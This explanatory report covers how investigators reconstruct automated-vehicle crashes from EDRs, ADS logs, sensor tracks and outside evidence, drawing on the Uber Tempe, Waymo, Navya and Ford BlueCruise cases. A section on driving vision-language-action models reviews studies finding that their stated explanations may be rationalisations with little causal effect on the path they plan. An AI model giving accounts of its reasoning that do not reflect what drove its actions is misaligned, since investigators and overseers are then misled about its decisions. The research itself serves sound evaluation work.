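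At 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS predicted a collision. Uber had limited its braking to 7 m/s², although police calculated that the SUV could have slowed at about 9 m/s² on that road. Uber had also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. If a hazard required braking beyond these limits, the ADS began a one-second pause that Uber called "action suppression". During the pause, the ADS held back from braking while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary braking. The operator received no alert when the pause began.

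When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The ADS was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says it is unclear, because of a slight communication delay, whether this slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. The recorded speed falls more steeply in the last 0.2 seconds than in the second before, which suggests that it did, but the interval is too short to be sure.

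The operator looked down towards her phone from about six seconds until about one second before impact, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the ADS. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak oversight of its operators.

TRL's comparison identifies two separate failures. For most of the approach, the woman was in view but the ADS perceived her as something else, which was a failure of perception and prediction. In the last 1.2 seconds, it detected an object in its path but did not brake, because Uber had designed it not to. Better sensors would have changed that decision only by making the ADS recognise the danger sooner.

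### What the Volvo's own recorders could show

An EDR that met only the minimum American standard could have saved no data from the Tempe crash. The SUV slowed by only about 3 km/h between the operator's last-moment steering and her braking 0.7 seconds after impact, far less than the change needed to trigger recording, and no airbag deployed.

Volvo's modules exceeded the minimum, saving 8 to 15 seconds of data depending on the module. Their record of the SUV's motion agreed with Uber's log, which gave the NTSB a check on the speeds. They contained no data on the operation of Volvo's own collision-avoidance systems, because Uber's ADS switched those off whenever it was driving.

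Without the ADS log, this record could have been misleading. The SUV slowed from 72 to 63 km/h in the last two and a half seconds, mostly for a right turn at the next junction. The ADS had planned that turn 3.6 seconds before impact, before it had predicted any collision, but without the log the slowing looks like a late reaction to the pedestrian. Volvo's restraint module also tightened the operator's seat belt 1.7 seconds after impact because it had detected a possible departure from the road. The SUV had not left the road, and the NTSB attributes the signal to the SUV's second contact with the pedestrian.

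An EDR could have established the speed at impact and probably that nobody pressed the brake beforehand. At two samples a second, it probably would not have shown that the operator steered 0.02 seconds before the impact rather than after it. It would not have recorded the detection at 5.6 seconds before impact, the changing classifications, the discarded positions or the suppressed braking. The ADS log alone would not have explained all of these. Investigators learned why the predicted path kept returning to "stationary" from Uber's explanation of how its software handled a change of classification.

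### When an object is missing from the list

In the Tempe crash, the object list contained an entry for the woman, but with the wrong label. An investigator who searched the list for pedestrians would have found none and might have concluded that the sensors had missed her. It is safer to search by position, looking for anything the ADS recorded where she was walking.

A list with no entry at that position is harder to interpret. Suppose the ADS log from the car that hit the cyclist shows only a parked van until half a second before impact. The object list would be the same whether the cyclist had not yet reached the road, the sensors missed the cyclist because the van was in the way or a lens was dirty, or the sensors picked up the bicycle and the software discarded the signal as noise.

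Raw data can usually show whether the software discarded something. If lidar points from a bicycle-sized object appear beside the van for a full second before the object is added to the software's object list, the sensors had detected the cyclist and the software was slow to accept it. This becomes less certain with distance. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically receives about 90 points from a person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres, but only about seven at 70 metres. An investigator who knows where the person was will be more confident that those seven points show a person than the software could have been at the time.

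Raw sensor data are much less useful for determining whether an object was absent or the sensors missed it. A gap in the lidar data may mean that the road was empty or that a dark surface reflected too little light. To determine which, investigators need evidence from a source other than the car's sensors, such as security camera footage or a cyclist's account.

Images have the same weakness at night. In both forward-facing videos from Tempe, the woman becomes visible, shoes first, only about two seconds before impact, although the radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Four days later, police drove the same SUV slowly towards an officer standing near the crash site in dark clothes with a bicycle. The driver reported seeing her from 637 feet (194 metres). Knowing that someone would be there probably helped, but NTSB investigators also found the road considerably easier to see at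 that hour than the video suggests. If a DSSAD had stored only images, a reader could have concluded that the woman appeared too late for anyone to stop.

### Running the software again

If the raw data survive, engineers can run them through the version of the software that was in the car at the time. This lets them recover intermediate results that were not saved during the drive, such as a detection that lasted a few tenths of a second before the software discarded it. They can also change one thing, such as keeping an object's tracked positions when its classification changes, to see whether that would have corrected the prediction.

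According to the NTSB's technical report, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software, from September 2018. This version correctly classified the woman when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the SUV's path and began braking more than four seconds before the impact. That would have left about 80 metres, enough to stop from 72 km/h at a gentle 2.5 m/s².

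This result is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to identify her in time, but weaker evidence that Uber had solved the general problem, because its engineers knew about this crash when they changed the software. It also does not show which changes mattered, because the new version kept an object's earlier positions, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, no longer suppressed braking and included other changes. Uber also ran the test itself and reported the result to the NTSB.

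The NTSB's final report describes the same exercise only as a simulation of the circumstances, including the woman's known positions, so the software may not have processed the original lidar points. Software that does process them has to find the pedestrian in them, whereas a simulated scene can be much cleaner than the real one. Volvo's simulation of its own emergency braking, for example, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's walk, but it assumed ideal sensors, so it could not test whether Volvo's radar and camera would have recognised her.

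Recorded data also stop being valid once the rerun car makes a different decision from the real one, so a rerun is most reliable up to that point. Uber's newer software started braking four seconds early, but the recorded images and lidar points came from an SUV that kept going. From then on, engineers have to simulate what the sensors would have picked up from a slower car.

Even rerunning the original version of the software may not reproduce the original result. The engineers also need the same map, settings, sensor calibration and timing. Timing can differ because a computer in a moving car may receive data late or skip some when it is busy, while a laboratory computer can take as long as it needs. If the software requires three consistent lidar sweeps before it accepts an object, at ten sweeps a second, one skipped sweep can delay detection by 0.3 seconds. At 72 km/h, the car travels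 6 metres in that time.

Some driving models also make random choices when they generate a path. Engineers can control these choices by saving the seed, the number from which the computer derives them. As a check on its method, *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by Uber AV Labs, fed three models their own unaltered reasoning with the seed fixed, and the predicted paths did not change in any of 24 tests. When one of the models drove through a simulated street, where each small movement affects the next image, the matched runs averaged 0.6 metres apart after 5.9 seconds. That difference was small enough to be chance, but half a metre can determine whether a car hits a cyclist. If the seed is missing, engineers should rerun the crash many times and report how often each outcome occurs.

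### Models that explain themselves

In Tempe, the NTSB followed the system's classifications through time. An investigator can't do this with an end-to-end model that produces no object list. Many recent models, called vision-language-action models, instead describe the scene in text and give a reason, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, before they output a path. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, hoped that explanations would help with what the International Telecommunication Union calls the Molly problem, in which a driverless car hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. The text can help with this only if it reflects what actually determined the path.

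*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that a coherent explanation may be a rationalisation with no causal link to the driving decision. The way developers train the models makes this a real possibility. In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), for example, training starts with a recorded movement, and other AI models choose the reason in the scene that best fits it. The paper acknowledges that the same movement can have several causes. Given the Tempe SUV's last two seconds, this kind of labelling might well have attributed the slowing to the pedestrian instead of the right turn.

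Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its planned path by changing the text and leaving the images alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They reversed the stated decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", measured how far the path moved compared with a harmless rewording, and compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras. In AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text had about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with dots had about 16%. These two models seem to need some text in that position, but its meaning seems to have little effect on the path. For Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, changes of meaning had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the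 cameras.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same contrast between ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 but interpreted Alpamayo's result more favourably. One piece of ORION's own text made it plan to travel 0.44 metres less over three seconds. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. When the road was empty and the researchers inserted text describing a car ahead, it travelled 20 metres less over 5.9 seconds. They treat the size of this effect as an upper limit, because the simulated images differed from the model's training images and may have made it rely more on the text.

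A model's explanation can also match its path without causing it. AutoVLA went in the direction it had stated in 187 of 202 cases, even though changing the text barely affected where it went. Alpamayo 1.5, whose path did respond to the text, went in the stated direction in only 71 of 155 cases, slightly worse than a coin toss. Part of that mismatch may arise because Manalu and colleagues measured direction by the side on which the path ended, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up to the right. Even so, an investigator should not treat "moved left to avoid a cyclist" as evidence that the model responded to a cyclist, or even that the car moved left.

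A sudden change in the model's explanation may still help an investigator find the moment when its behaviour changed. *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports tests in which researchers degraded the sensor input of an earlier Alpamayo model with fog, noise and other disturbances. The model's path shifted by 4.1 metres on average when the explanation stayed the same and by 21.8 metres when it changed. However, the explanation is an unreliable indicator, because under severe noise the path shifted by 8.6 metres even when the explanation stayed the same.

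Developers could instead let the explanation affect the vehicle's path. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote down facts about the scene, such as a red light or the distance to the vehicle ahead. Fixed rules then rejected or shortened any path from the driving model that contradicted those facts. When this check intervenes, the log can show which fact caused the change. The fact may be wrong, since the model missed about a third of red lights in real images, but an investigator can compare it with the image and find the error. It is less clear whether the facts improve driving. The check raised the score on a set of difficult scenes by 2.4 points, but most of that gain might have come from changing the path at all, rather than from the facts. A version of the check in a stronger system lowered the score on ordinary scenes by two points. The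 check also explains only its own interventions, not how the driving model chose the original path.

The most useful things to save from the driving model are its input images, its exact version, the random seed and the path it produced. An investigator could then repeat another of Manalu and colleagues' tests, in which they erased the object named in the model's explanation from the images and ran the model again. If erasing a cyclist left the path unchanged, the model was probably not responding to the cyclist, even if its explanation mentioned one. The editing has to be thorough, because a model can react to traces of the erased object. The researchers discarded images in which, for example, they had removed a car but the glare of its tail lights remained on the road.

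## What one vehicle's record shows about other road users

In Tempe, investigators used Uber's log to trace the pedestrian's path as well as the SUV's. The data about the pedestrian were less direct because a vehicle has sensors on its own wheels, pedals and steering, but has to estimate what other road users are doing from the outside and cannot observe some things about them at all.

| | Host vehicle's data about itself | Its estimate of another road user | What it cannot observe |
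|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Measured at the wheels | Calculated from radar, lidar or images | Speed before the road user came into view |
| **Braking** | Pedal switch, brake command, deceleration | Loss of speed; brake lights, if a camera has a clear view | How hard the driver pressed the pedal |
| **Steering** | Steering angle and torque | Change of direction | Steering that has not yet changed the vehicle's path |
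| **Attention** | Cabin video, if the car has a camera | Sometimes a turned head or a phone, visible through a window | What the person noticed |
| **Intent** | The path the ADS planned | Indicators, hand signals, movement | What the person meant to do |

If another car slows at 2 m/s², the host vehicle's log shows the same loss of speed whether the driver is braking gently on dry asphalt or pressing the pedal hard on ice. Brake lights help only a little, because many electric cars switch them on when the driver lifts off the accelerator.

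### What a plain EDR yields

An EDR has no outward-facing sensors, but its delta-V contains some information about the other vehicle, because two colliding vehicles push on each other with equal force. If they collide in a straight line, the speed at which they were closing is

closing speed = delta-V × (m₁ + m₂) / (m₂ × (1 + e))

where m₁ is the host's mass, m₂ is the other vehicle's mass and e is the coefficient of restitution. This coefficient is the speed at which the vehicles separate after the impact, as a fraction of the speed at which they came together. It is zero if they stay together, and usually small in a serious crash because the bodywork crumples instead of springing back.

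Suppose a 2,000 kg host is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when it hits a 1,500 kg car head-on, and its EDR records a delta-V of 8 m/s. A force of equal size acts on the lighter car for the same time, so that car's velocity changes by 8 × 2,000 / 1,500, or 10.7 m/s. The two changes add up to 18.7 m/s, which equals the closing speed plus the rebound speed. If the coefficient of restitution, e, is 0.1, the rebound speed is a tenth of the closing speed, so the closing speed is 18.7 / 1.1, or 17 m/s. The host was travelling at 15 m/s, so the other car was approaching at about 2 m/s (7 km/h).

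This result is very sensitive to the inputs because it is a small difference between two large numbers. With the 10% error in delta-V that the regulations allow, the other car's speed could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.7 m/s. If the true delta-V was 10% lower than recorded and e was 0.2, the closing speed was 14 m/s and the other car was moving away at 1 m/s. The investigator therefore cannot tell whether the other driver was creeping forward, waiting or reversing.

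The same calculation is much better at ruling out high speeds. If the other car had been doing 50 km/h, as a witness might claim, the closing speed would have been about 29 m/s and the host's delta-V about 13.6 m/s. In an ordinary frontal impact, no plausible error would make the recorder show 8 m/s instead, unless the sensor clipped or came loose.

A car's EDR is most informative about vehicles much heavier than the car, because the formula multiplies delta-V by a factor that depends on the two masses. If the same host hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, that factor is about 23, so an error of 0.1 m/s in delta-V becomes 2.3 m/s in the closing speed. For a 40-tonne truck the factor is 1.05, and the calculated closing speed would barely change if the truck really weighed 30 tonnes.

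Even a good estimate of the other vehicle's speed covers only the moment of impact. The host's EDR records the same delta-V whether the other driver braked from 80 km/h to 7 km/h or had been travelling at a steady 7 km/h.

### How accurately sensors track other vehicles

An ADS log can contain the other vehicle's whole visible path instead of a single speed. Researchers can check the accuracy of that path only if they know how the other vehicle actually moved, and they seldom do. Berthold, Forkel and Maehlisch (2026), in *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors*, compared well-known driving datasets and found that none with camera or lidar recordings included true motion data for the surrounding vehicles. They made their own dataset by fitting seven vehicles with satellite and inertial instruments, accurate to about a centimetre in perfect conditions, and driving them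 around an eighth vehicle.

Another check comes from a 2025 event for driverless race cars in Abu Dhabi, where the teams shared their cars' position and speed data after each test session. In *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing*, Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues (2026) compared these data with their own car's sensor estimates from 315 seconds of chasing another car. They then repeated the calculation with one type of sensor left out. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

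| Sensors used | Position error along the track | Position error across the track | Speed error | Longest tracking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lidar and radar** | 1.17 m | 0.41 m | 0.95 m/s | 73 m |
| **Cameras and radar** | 1.72 m | 0.53 m | 1.13 m/s | 95 m |
| **Cameras and lidar** | 1.54 m | 0.42 m | 1.43 m/s | 77 m |
| **All three** | 1.40 m | 0.41 m | 0.77 m/s | 96 m |

With all three sensors, the speed error was under 3 km/h, which is good enough for most disputes about speeding. The sideways error of 0.41 metres is more of a problem in disputes about which car crossed a lane line, since a car can properly drive 30 centimetres from the line. Adding cameras to lidar and radar made the log more complete but slightly increased the error along the track, because the cameras let the software follow the other car beyond the lidar's range, where positions are less exact.

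These figures are only a rough guide to ordinary roads. Race cars are harder to track because they are so fast, but the software only had to recognise one type of vehicle, on a track it had mapped in advance. The test included no pedestrians or cyclists.

Radar improves the speed estimate because it measures speed directly, from the Doppler shift in the reflected signal. *An RLS-Based Instantaneous Velocity Estimator for Extended Radar Tracking* (2020), a test with Renault electric cars, used a radar that could distinguish speeds only 0.12 m/s apart. But radar measures only motion towards or away from the sensor, so a car that crosses the host's path at a right angle produces almost no Doppler shift, however fast it is going.

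For a car at any other angle, the software can divide the measured speed by the cosine of the angle between the radar beam and the car's heading. Xie, Lisus and Barfoot (2026), in *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?*, did this with a radar that scans four times a second, and discarded measurements taken at more than 75 degrees. At large angles, a small error in the heading causes a large error in the calculated speed. If the true angle is 70 degrees and the software estimates 75, the calculated speed is about a third too high.

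In one example from Xie and colleagues, the radar estimate of another vehicle's speed was 7.5 m/s and the reference speed was 8.8 m/s. Their tracking software's accuracy score when it started from such estimates was 99.7% of its score when it started from the reference speeds. The score measures how well the software follows vehicles, so the estimates were good enough for tracking but could still be too rough for a dispute about speeding. The reference speeds came from lidar on the same vehicle as the radar, so even a perfect match would not prove that the speeds were correct. The comparison is still useful to investigators, who will often have both of these sources but no measurements from the other car.

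### Assumptions and smoothing in the tracks

When an object first appears, the tracking software has a position for it but usually no speed, so it assumes one. Malvezzi and colleagues give every new object the host vehicle's speed, reasoning that race cars normally travel at similar speeds. Other trackers start at zero.

In one test, a race car approached a stopped car at nearly 60 m/s (216 km/h) and detected it at about 80 metres. The software's first estimate of the stopped car's speed was therefore over 200 km/h. The estimate fell to 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) after 0.15 seconds and almost to zero after 0.35 seconds. The software needed several detections to confirm the object, but a detailed log might include the estimates from before that point. An investigator who relied on the first estimate would wrongly report that the stopped car was speeding.

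Errors last longer when another vehicle's motion changes suddenly. When a car braked abruptly beside the host vehicle, the estimate of its speed was wrong by up to 5 m/s (18 km/h) and took about 1.75 seconds to converge on the correct value. A log can therefore show another driver's emergency braking as later and gentler than it was, or barely show it if the crash comes first.

The software also estimated the other car's direction from an assumed racing line. When the car turned wider than that line, the estimate was wrong by up to 9 degrees. Software for public roads may similarly assume that vehicles follow their lanes, as Uber's did in Tempe. In a dispute over whether a driver drifted out of the lane, the investigator should find out how much of the recorded direction was measured and how much came from this assumption.

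Engineers can improve a track after the drive by reprocessing it with data that came later. Xie and colleagues did this to make their reference data. Reprocessing cut the typical spread in a stationary car's recorded position from 0.43 metres to 0.04. It also removed a 1.2-metre sideways jump that came from a poor detection but could easily have been mistaken for a swerve. It joined two fragments of another car's path that were 2.39 seconds apart. The positions in such a gap are only estimates, and they could miss a driver braking and speeding up again in that time.

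Smoothing can also remove real swerves and braking. If a driver brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second and the software averages over a one-second window centred on each moment, the peak falls to 4 m/s² and the braking seems to start up to half a second early. The driver would then appear to have reacted sooner and less sharply than they did.

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared a large set of vehicle tracks that Waymo published for researchers with footage they filmed from a helicopter of driverless taxis and surrounding traffic in Phoenix. Waymo had smoothed its tracks using both earlier and later sensor data, and they showed fewer short gaps between vehicles and less abrupt braking than the footage. Smoothing may explain only part of the difference, because Waymo collected its data in several cities before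 2021, while the helicopter flew in 2023, when the taxis had newer software.

An investigator should ask for the tracks as the vehicle calculated them at the time, along with the raw sensor data. Processed data often show more accurately where a car was, but they can be less accurate about when its driver braked.

### The Los Angeles freeway crash

A crash on 13 May 2024 shows how much can be learned from an estimate of another vehicle's speed. Shortly before 1 a.m., a Waymo vehicle with a test driver aboard and its ADS engaged was travelling east behind a box truck on the 10 Freeway in Los Angeles. A car approached from behind, moved partly into the next lane, struck the Waymo's rear left corner and then hit the central barrier.

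Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces Waymo's report to the regulator, which gives the Waymo vehicle's speed as 34 mph (55 km/h) but describes the other car only as travelling "at a high rate of speed". According to The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving robots, Waymo told a local television station that the other car was doing about 86 mph (138 km/h) where the limit was 65 mph.

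Waymo does not seem to have explained how it arrived at 86 mph, but the figure is well within what such sensors can measure. The cars were closing at 52 mph, or 23 m/s, so the last 60 metres took about 2.6 seconds. Position errors of 1.4 metres at each end of that distance, in opposite directions, would change the calculated speed by only about 2.4 mph. Even an error of 5 m/s, the worst in the racing test, would leave the other car doing 75 mph. Unless something was badly wrong with the sensors or the calculation, the other car's driver was speeding.

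The 86 mph figure could be the car's speed at impact, its highest speed or its average over the approach, so it is unclear whether the driver had braked, for example from 100 mph, or never reacted. The move towards the next lane could have been a late attempt to avoid the Waymo or a drift by a driver who had not noticed it. The Waymo's sensors could help to distinguish these by showing when the car began to move across, but they could not show what the driver had seen.

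The Waymo's speed of 34 mph, barely half the limit, also needs explaining. Its position behind the truck suggests slow traffic, and its log should show how fast the truck was going. A spokesperson's figure for the other car alone does not provide this information. The California Highway Patrol believed speed was a factor, but authorities could not say which vehicle was at fault.

The host's EDR would have been a poor substitute for its outward-facing sensors. The momentum formula assumes that the vehicles meet squarely, but in a corner-to-corner collision they may scrape past each other and transfer only part of the momentum. A small delta-V would then have made the other car seem much slower than it was.

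### Hidden areas and close contact

The host can record nothing about a road user who is behind something solid, and the hidden area is often larger than people expect. Suppose the host's sensor passes 2 metres to the side of a parked van, and a pedestrian walks out 1 metre beyond the van's far end. When the sensor is 20 metres short of that end, its line of sight along the pedestrian's path reaches only 10 centimetres behind the line of the van's side, and at 5 metres it reaches 40 centimetres. The pedestrian's recorded path therefore begins almost at the moment of stepping into the road, and the investigator cannot tell from it whether the person ran from a doorway or stood waiting for a gap.

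Moving vehicles can hide other vehicles too. In another test by Malvezzi and colleagues, the race car was following a car that suddenly braked at 7 m/s². The race car pulled out to overtake, and a stopped car came into view 52 metres ahead. The software's speed estimate for the stopped car reached zero within two updates. After a real crash, an investigator could tell from such a log that the car was stationary when it came into view, but not whether it had stopped a second or a minute earlier.

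As Xie and colleagues point out, radar signals can travel around obstacles and sometimes reveal vehicles hidden from lidar. But radar also produces false objects. Berthold and colleagues measured a delivery van with a plastic cargo box, which lets some of the signal through. Reflections inside the box can create detections far behind the van, which an investigator might mistake for a hidden vehicle.

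Chapman (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, warns that camera-based detection becomes less reliable when an object is within 2 metres, so the record may be weakest at the moment of contact. In July 2024, Waymo reported to the California authorities that a cyclist had put a hand on one of its stationary vehicles, backed the bicycle up slightly, dropped it and fallen. The company thought the contact might have been intentional and wrote that it was "not clear" whether the vehicle and the bicycle had touched.

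### What the truck driver expected

A stationary vehicle can record a lot about how other road users behave. In December 2024, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in Los Angeles when an SUV came through the junction from the opposite direction. According to Waymo, the SUV ran a red light, hit a car on the cross street, swerved, narrowly missing a pedestrian, and then hit the Waymo and a pickup truck.

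The sensors could track nearly all of this, but the SUV's red light was probably an inference, because signals for oncoming traffic face away from the vehicle. Opposite directions often get a red light at the same time, but not at every junction. The timing record from the traffic lights would show whether the SUV's light was red. Nothing in the vehicle could establish whether the SUV's driver was drunk, ill or fleeing.

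On 8 November 2017, a delivery truck backing into an alley in Las Vegas hit a Navya Arma, a small driverless shuttle on its first day of public service, with an attendant and seven passengers on board. The official cause of the minor collision included what the truck driver was thinking. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, Navya reported that the shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres, tracked it continuously and began to slow at 30 metres. It stopped about 3 metres away. The truck kept reversing, and 11 seconds later its right front tyre hit the shuttle.

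Three cameras built into the shuttle and a separate recording device from its operator, Keolis, confirmed Navya's report. The separate device started recording when the attendant struck the window with his palm to get the truck driver's attention. The NTSB gives the range of the shuttle's lidar as 40 metres in ideal conditions, which is shorter than the reported distance of first detection, so either another sensor made that detection or one of the two distances is approximate.

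This record showed where the truck was and that the shuttle had been standing still for 11 seconds, but not why the truck driver kept reversing. He seems to have been able to see the shuttle, although a passenger on the recording says that the driver "can't see this". Investigators put the truck and a stand-in for the shuttle in roughly their crash positions and found that parts of the shuttle would have been visible from the driver's seat, through the windows and in the mirrors.

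The truck driver said in an interview that he had seen the shuttle approach, knew it was automated and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He then looked left, waited for a pedestrian to clear the alley, and was turning his attention back to the right when the truck hit the shuttle. The NTSB's probable cause included his decision to back into the alley and his expectation that the shuttle would stop. The NTSB listed as a contributing factor that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control.

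Drivers can give self-serving accounts after a collision, and police had cited this driver for improper backing. But he admitted, against his own interest, that he had seen the shuttle and kept going, and the sight-line test supported his account. Without the interview, an investigator with perfect data from the shuttle could have reached the same conclusion as the passenger.

### The other vehicle's recorder

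The other vehicle's EDR is often the most useful second source, because it contains measurements of quantities that the host vehicle could only estimate. It may show whether the driver pressed the brake, when the driver released the accelerator, and how fast the car was going before it came into the host vehicle's view.

A second EDR also makes the momentum calculation much stronger. With a delta-V from each vehicle, the investigator can calculate the closing speed without knowing either mass, by dividing the sum of the delta-Vs by (1 + e). The investigator can then use the masses to check the two records against each other. In the head-on example, the lighter car should have recorded about 10.7 m/s. If it recorded only 7 m/s, the investigator should look for a clipped or dislodged sensor, an unexpected load, or a record from a different impact.

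In the Los Angeles crash, the speeding car hit both the Waymo and the barrier. If its EDR saved only the harder impact, the five seconds of data before that impact might still cover the approach to the Waymo, as long as the two impacts came close together. The investigator would have to work out which impact caused each drop in speed.

The other party's EDR data may be unavailable for several ordinary reasons. The other vehicle may be too old to have an EDR, or the impact may have been too mild to trigger it. Pedestrians and bicycles have no EDR. The other driver may also leave before anyone learns whose car it was. Companies reporting collisions to California use a form, as in Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, on which they are instructed to write "unk", for unknown, where they have no information on the other party. When both vehicles have records, the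 investigator still has to put them on a common timeline.

### Roadside cameras and passing vehicles

A camera on a building or a pole can show what was behind the parked van, and usually belongs to someone with no stake in the crash. An analyst can estimate a car's speed from the video by timing it between two marks a known distance apart. If the car covers 12 metres in 20 frames at 25 frames a second, its average speed is 15 m/s (54 km/h). Miscounting by one frame changes the estimate by about 5%, and unnoticed dropped frames can cause a larger error.

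*ForeSpeed* (2025) tested this kind of estimate with commercial forensic video software, using security cameras in different positions and with different settings. The average error was −0.96 mph, about the resolution of the speedometer that supplied the true speeds, so the method does not consistently overestimate or underestimate speed. Individual errors could still be much larger, since errors of +8 and −10 mph also average −1 mph. The method was notably sensitive to the camera's view of the scene.

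Speed is harder to estimate when nobody has calibrated the camera. *Calibration-Free Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2026) compared two automatic methods on video of cars driving towards a camera. The average error was 20.8% for the method that matches points on the car to a template and 15.0% for the one that tracks the movement of pixels. Leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of results reduced these errors to 14.3% and 11.7%, but an investigator with a single crash cannot know whether that estimate would be among those left out.

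The errors were largest at 20 to 30 mph, where they exceeded 20% for the template method. At 30 mph, an error of that size is 6 mph, which can change whether the driver appears to have been speeding. Many collisions with pedestrians happen at these speeds, so investigators have good reason to return to the site and measure distances in the camera's view.

Aerial film can be far more accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked the vehicle tracks from their helicopter film by hand and found that errors in average speed were typically about 0.06 m/s. Those averages often covered most of a minute, so the figure would not apply to a driver's last second of braking. Helicopters are also rarely overhead when a crash happens.

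Chapman warns that outside views from security cameras, passengers, other road users and the media may be subjective and biased. Camera footage can be biased because the person who releases a clip chooses where it starts. A clip that begins at the impact can leave out a provocation ten seconds earlier.

Other automated vehicles increasingly provide this kind of footage. ABC7's *Waymo driverless car avoids crash on 10 Freeway in LA, video shows* (2026) describes a video in which an out-of-control car hits a freeway wall and stops in front of an approaching Waymo, which steers around it. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, posted the video and said that street racing had caused the crash. The video is good evidence of how the out-of-control car moved once it was in view, but evidence of a race would have to come from earlier footage, the other drivers or their cars' recorders.

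A vehicle that passes a crash without hitting anything may not trigger an EDR or a detailed DSSAD recording, so its evidence survives only if the company's own log contains it and someone requests it in time.

### Messages between vehicles

Some vehicles broadcast their movements by radio to others nearby. *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (Veitas and Delaere, 2018) describes a European system in which each vehicle regularly sends its position, direction and speed, and sends a separate message if it detects an event such as a hazard. The messages have a range of several hundred metres. If the host vehicle saved the messages it received, its record could show a car hidden behind a truck or round a corner well before any camera or lidar could detect it.

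The messages would also give the host an estimate that depends on the sender's sensors rather than its own. If a skidding car takes its speed from its wheels, the speed it broadcasts will be too low, and so will the speed in its EDR. Agreement between the broadcast and the EDR is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

Each vehicle signs its messages with a security certificate that changes frequently so that no one can track a person's journeys. This also makes it difficult to identify the sender of a message. An investigator can try to match the message to a vehicle by position instead. This works on an empty road, but if two cars are side by side in lanes 3.5 metres apart and the broadcast positions are accurate only to 3 metres, the message could have come from either car.

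A parked van usually doesn't broadcast that a cyclist is behind it, and a bicycle is unlikely to carry a transmitter. Investigators will more often depend on a roadside camera or a witness for information about the people an EDR is most likely to miss.

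## How investigators combine the record with other evidence

EDRs, ADS logs, security cameras and phone company records all use separate clocks, and few of them give an exact position on the road. Investigators have to put the data on one timeline and one plan of the scene before comparing it.

Two American crashes from early 2024 illustrate most of the steps. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary cars on a highway at night while its driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance. The first crash, in San Antonio, killed one person, and the second, in Philadelphia, killed two. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) sets out which source supported each finding.

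### Securing, copying and decoding the data

The investigator secures the car first, because data can be lost after a crash as well as during it. Switching the car on may cause its computers to overwrite files, and a hard jolt during towing could in principle cause the EDR to overwrite an unlocked event.

Investigators need to request data on the manufacturer's servers just as early, because the manufacturer may not know about the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. One of Ford's data programmes had recorded part of the San Antonio trip once a second, but that recording ended five and a half minutes before impact. Another sent a short update whenever the driver-monitoring system changed state, and its last update came six seconds before impact. The wreck may hold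 more data than the servers. According to Tesla's *Vehicle Data Report* for owners, if the company has received only part of a log, the rest may still be in the car.

Next, the investigator copies the memory without interpreting it. If the car's wiring is too damaged, the investigator can connect a cable directly to the airbag module. Tesla's instructions cover this both for a module still in the car and for one on a workbench, with a separate 12-volt supply. The investigator then calculates a hash, a short code derived from the whole file. Changing even one bit would almost certainly change the hash, so anyone can later check that the copy is intact.

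Decoding turns the copied bytes into speeds and pedal positions. A stored value of 142 might mean 142 km/h, or 71 km/h if the recorder stores speed in steps of 0.5 km/h, so the decoder must match the recorder. Tesla (2019) has users upload the file to its report service and tells them to check that the report came from the latest version of the service. Its sample report contains two events 1.5 seconds apart. In a real case, the investigator would have to work out which impact caused each event.

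Police read the airbag modules in both Fords themselves, but the NTSB needed Ford to decrypt the data from the driver-monitoring and BlueCruise modules. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module had recorded nothing about the crash, so investigators could not tell whether any of the car's sensors had detected the stationary Honda. Ford suggested that the module had suddenly lost power.

### Aligning the clocks

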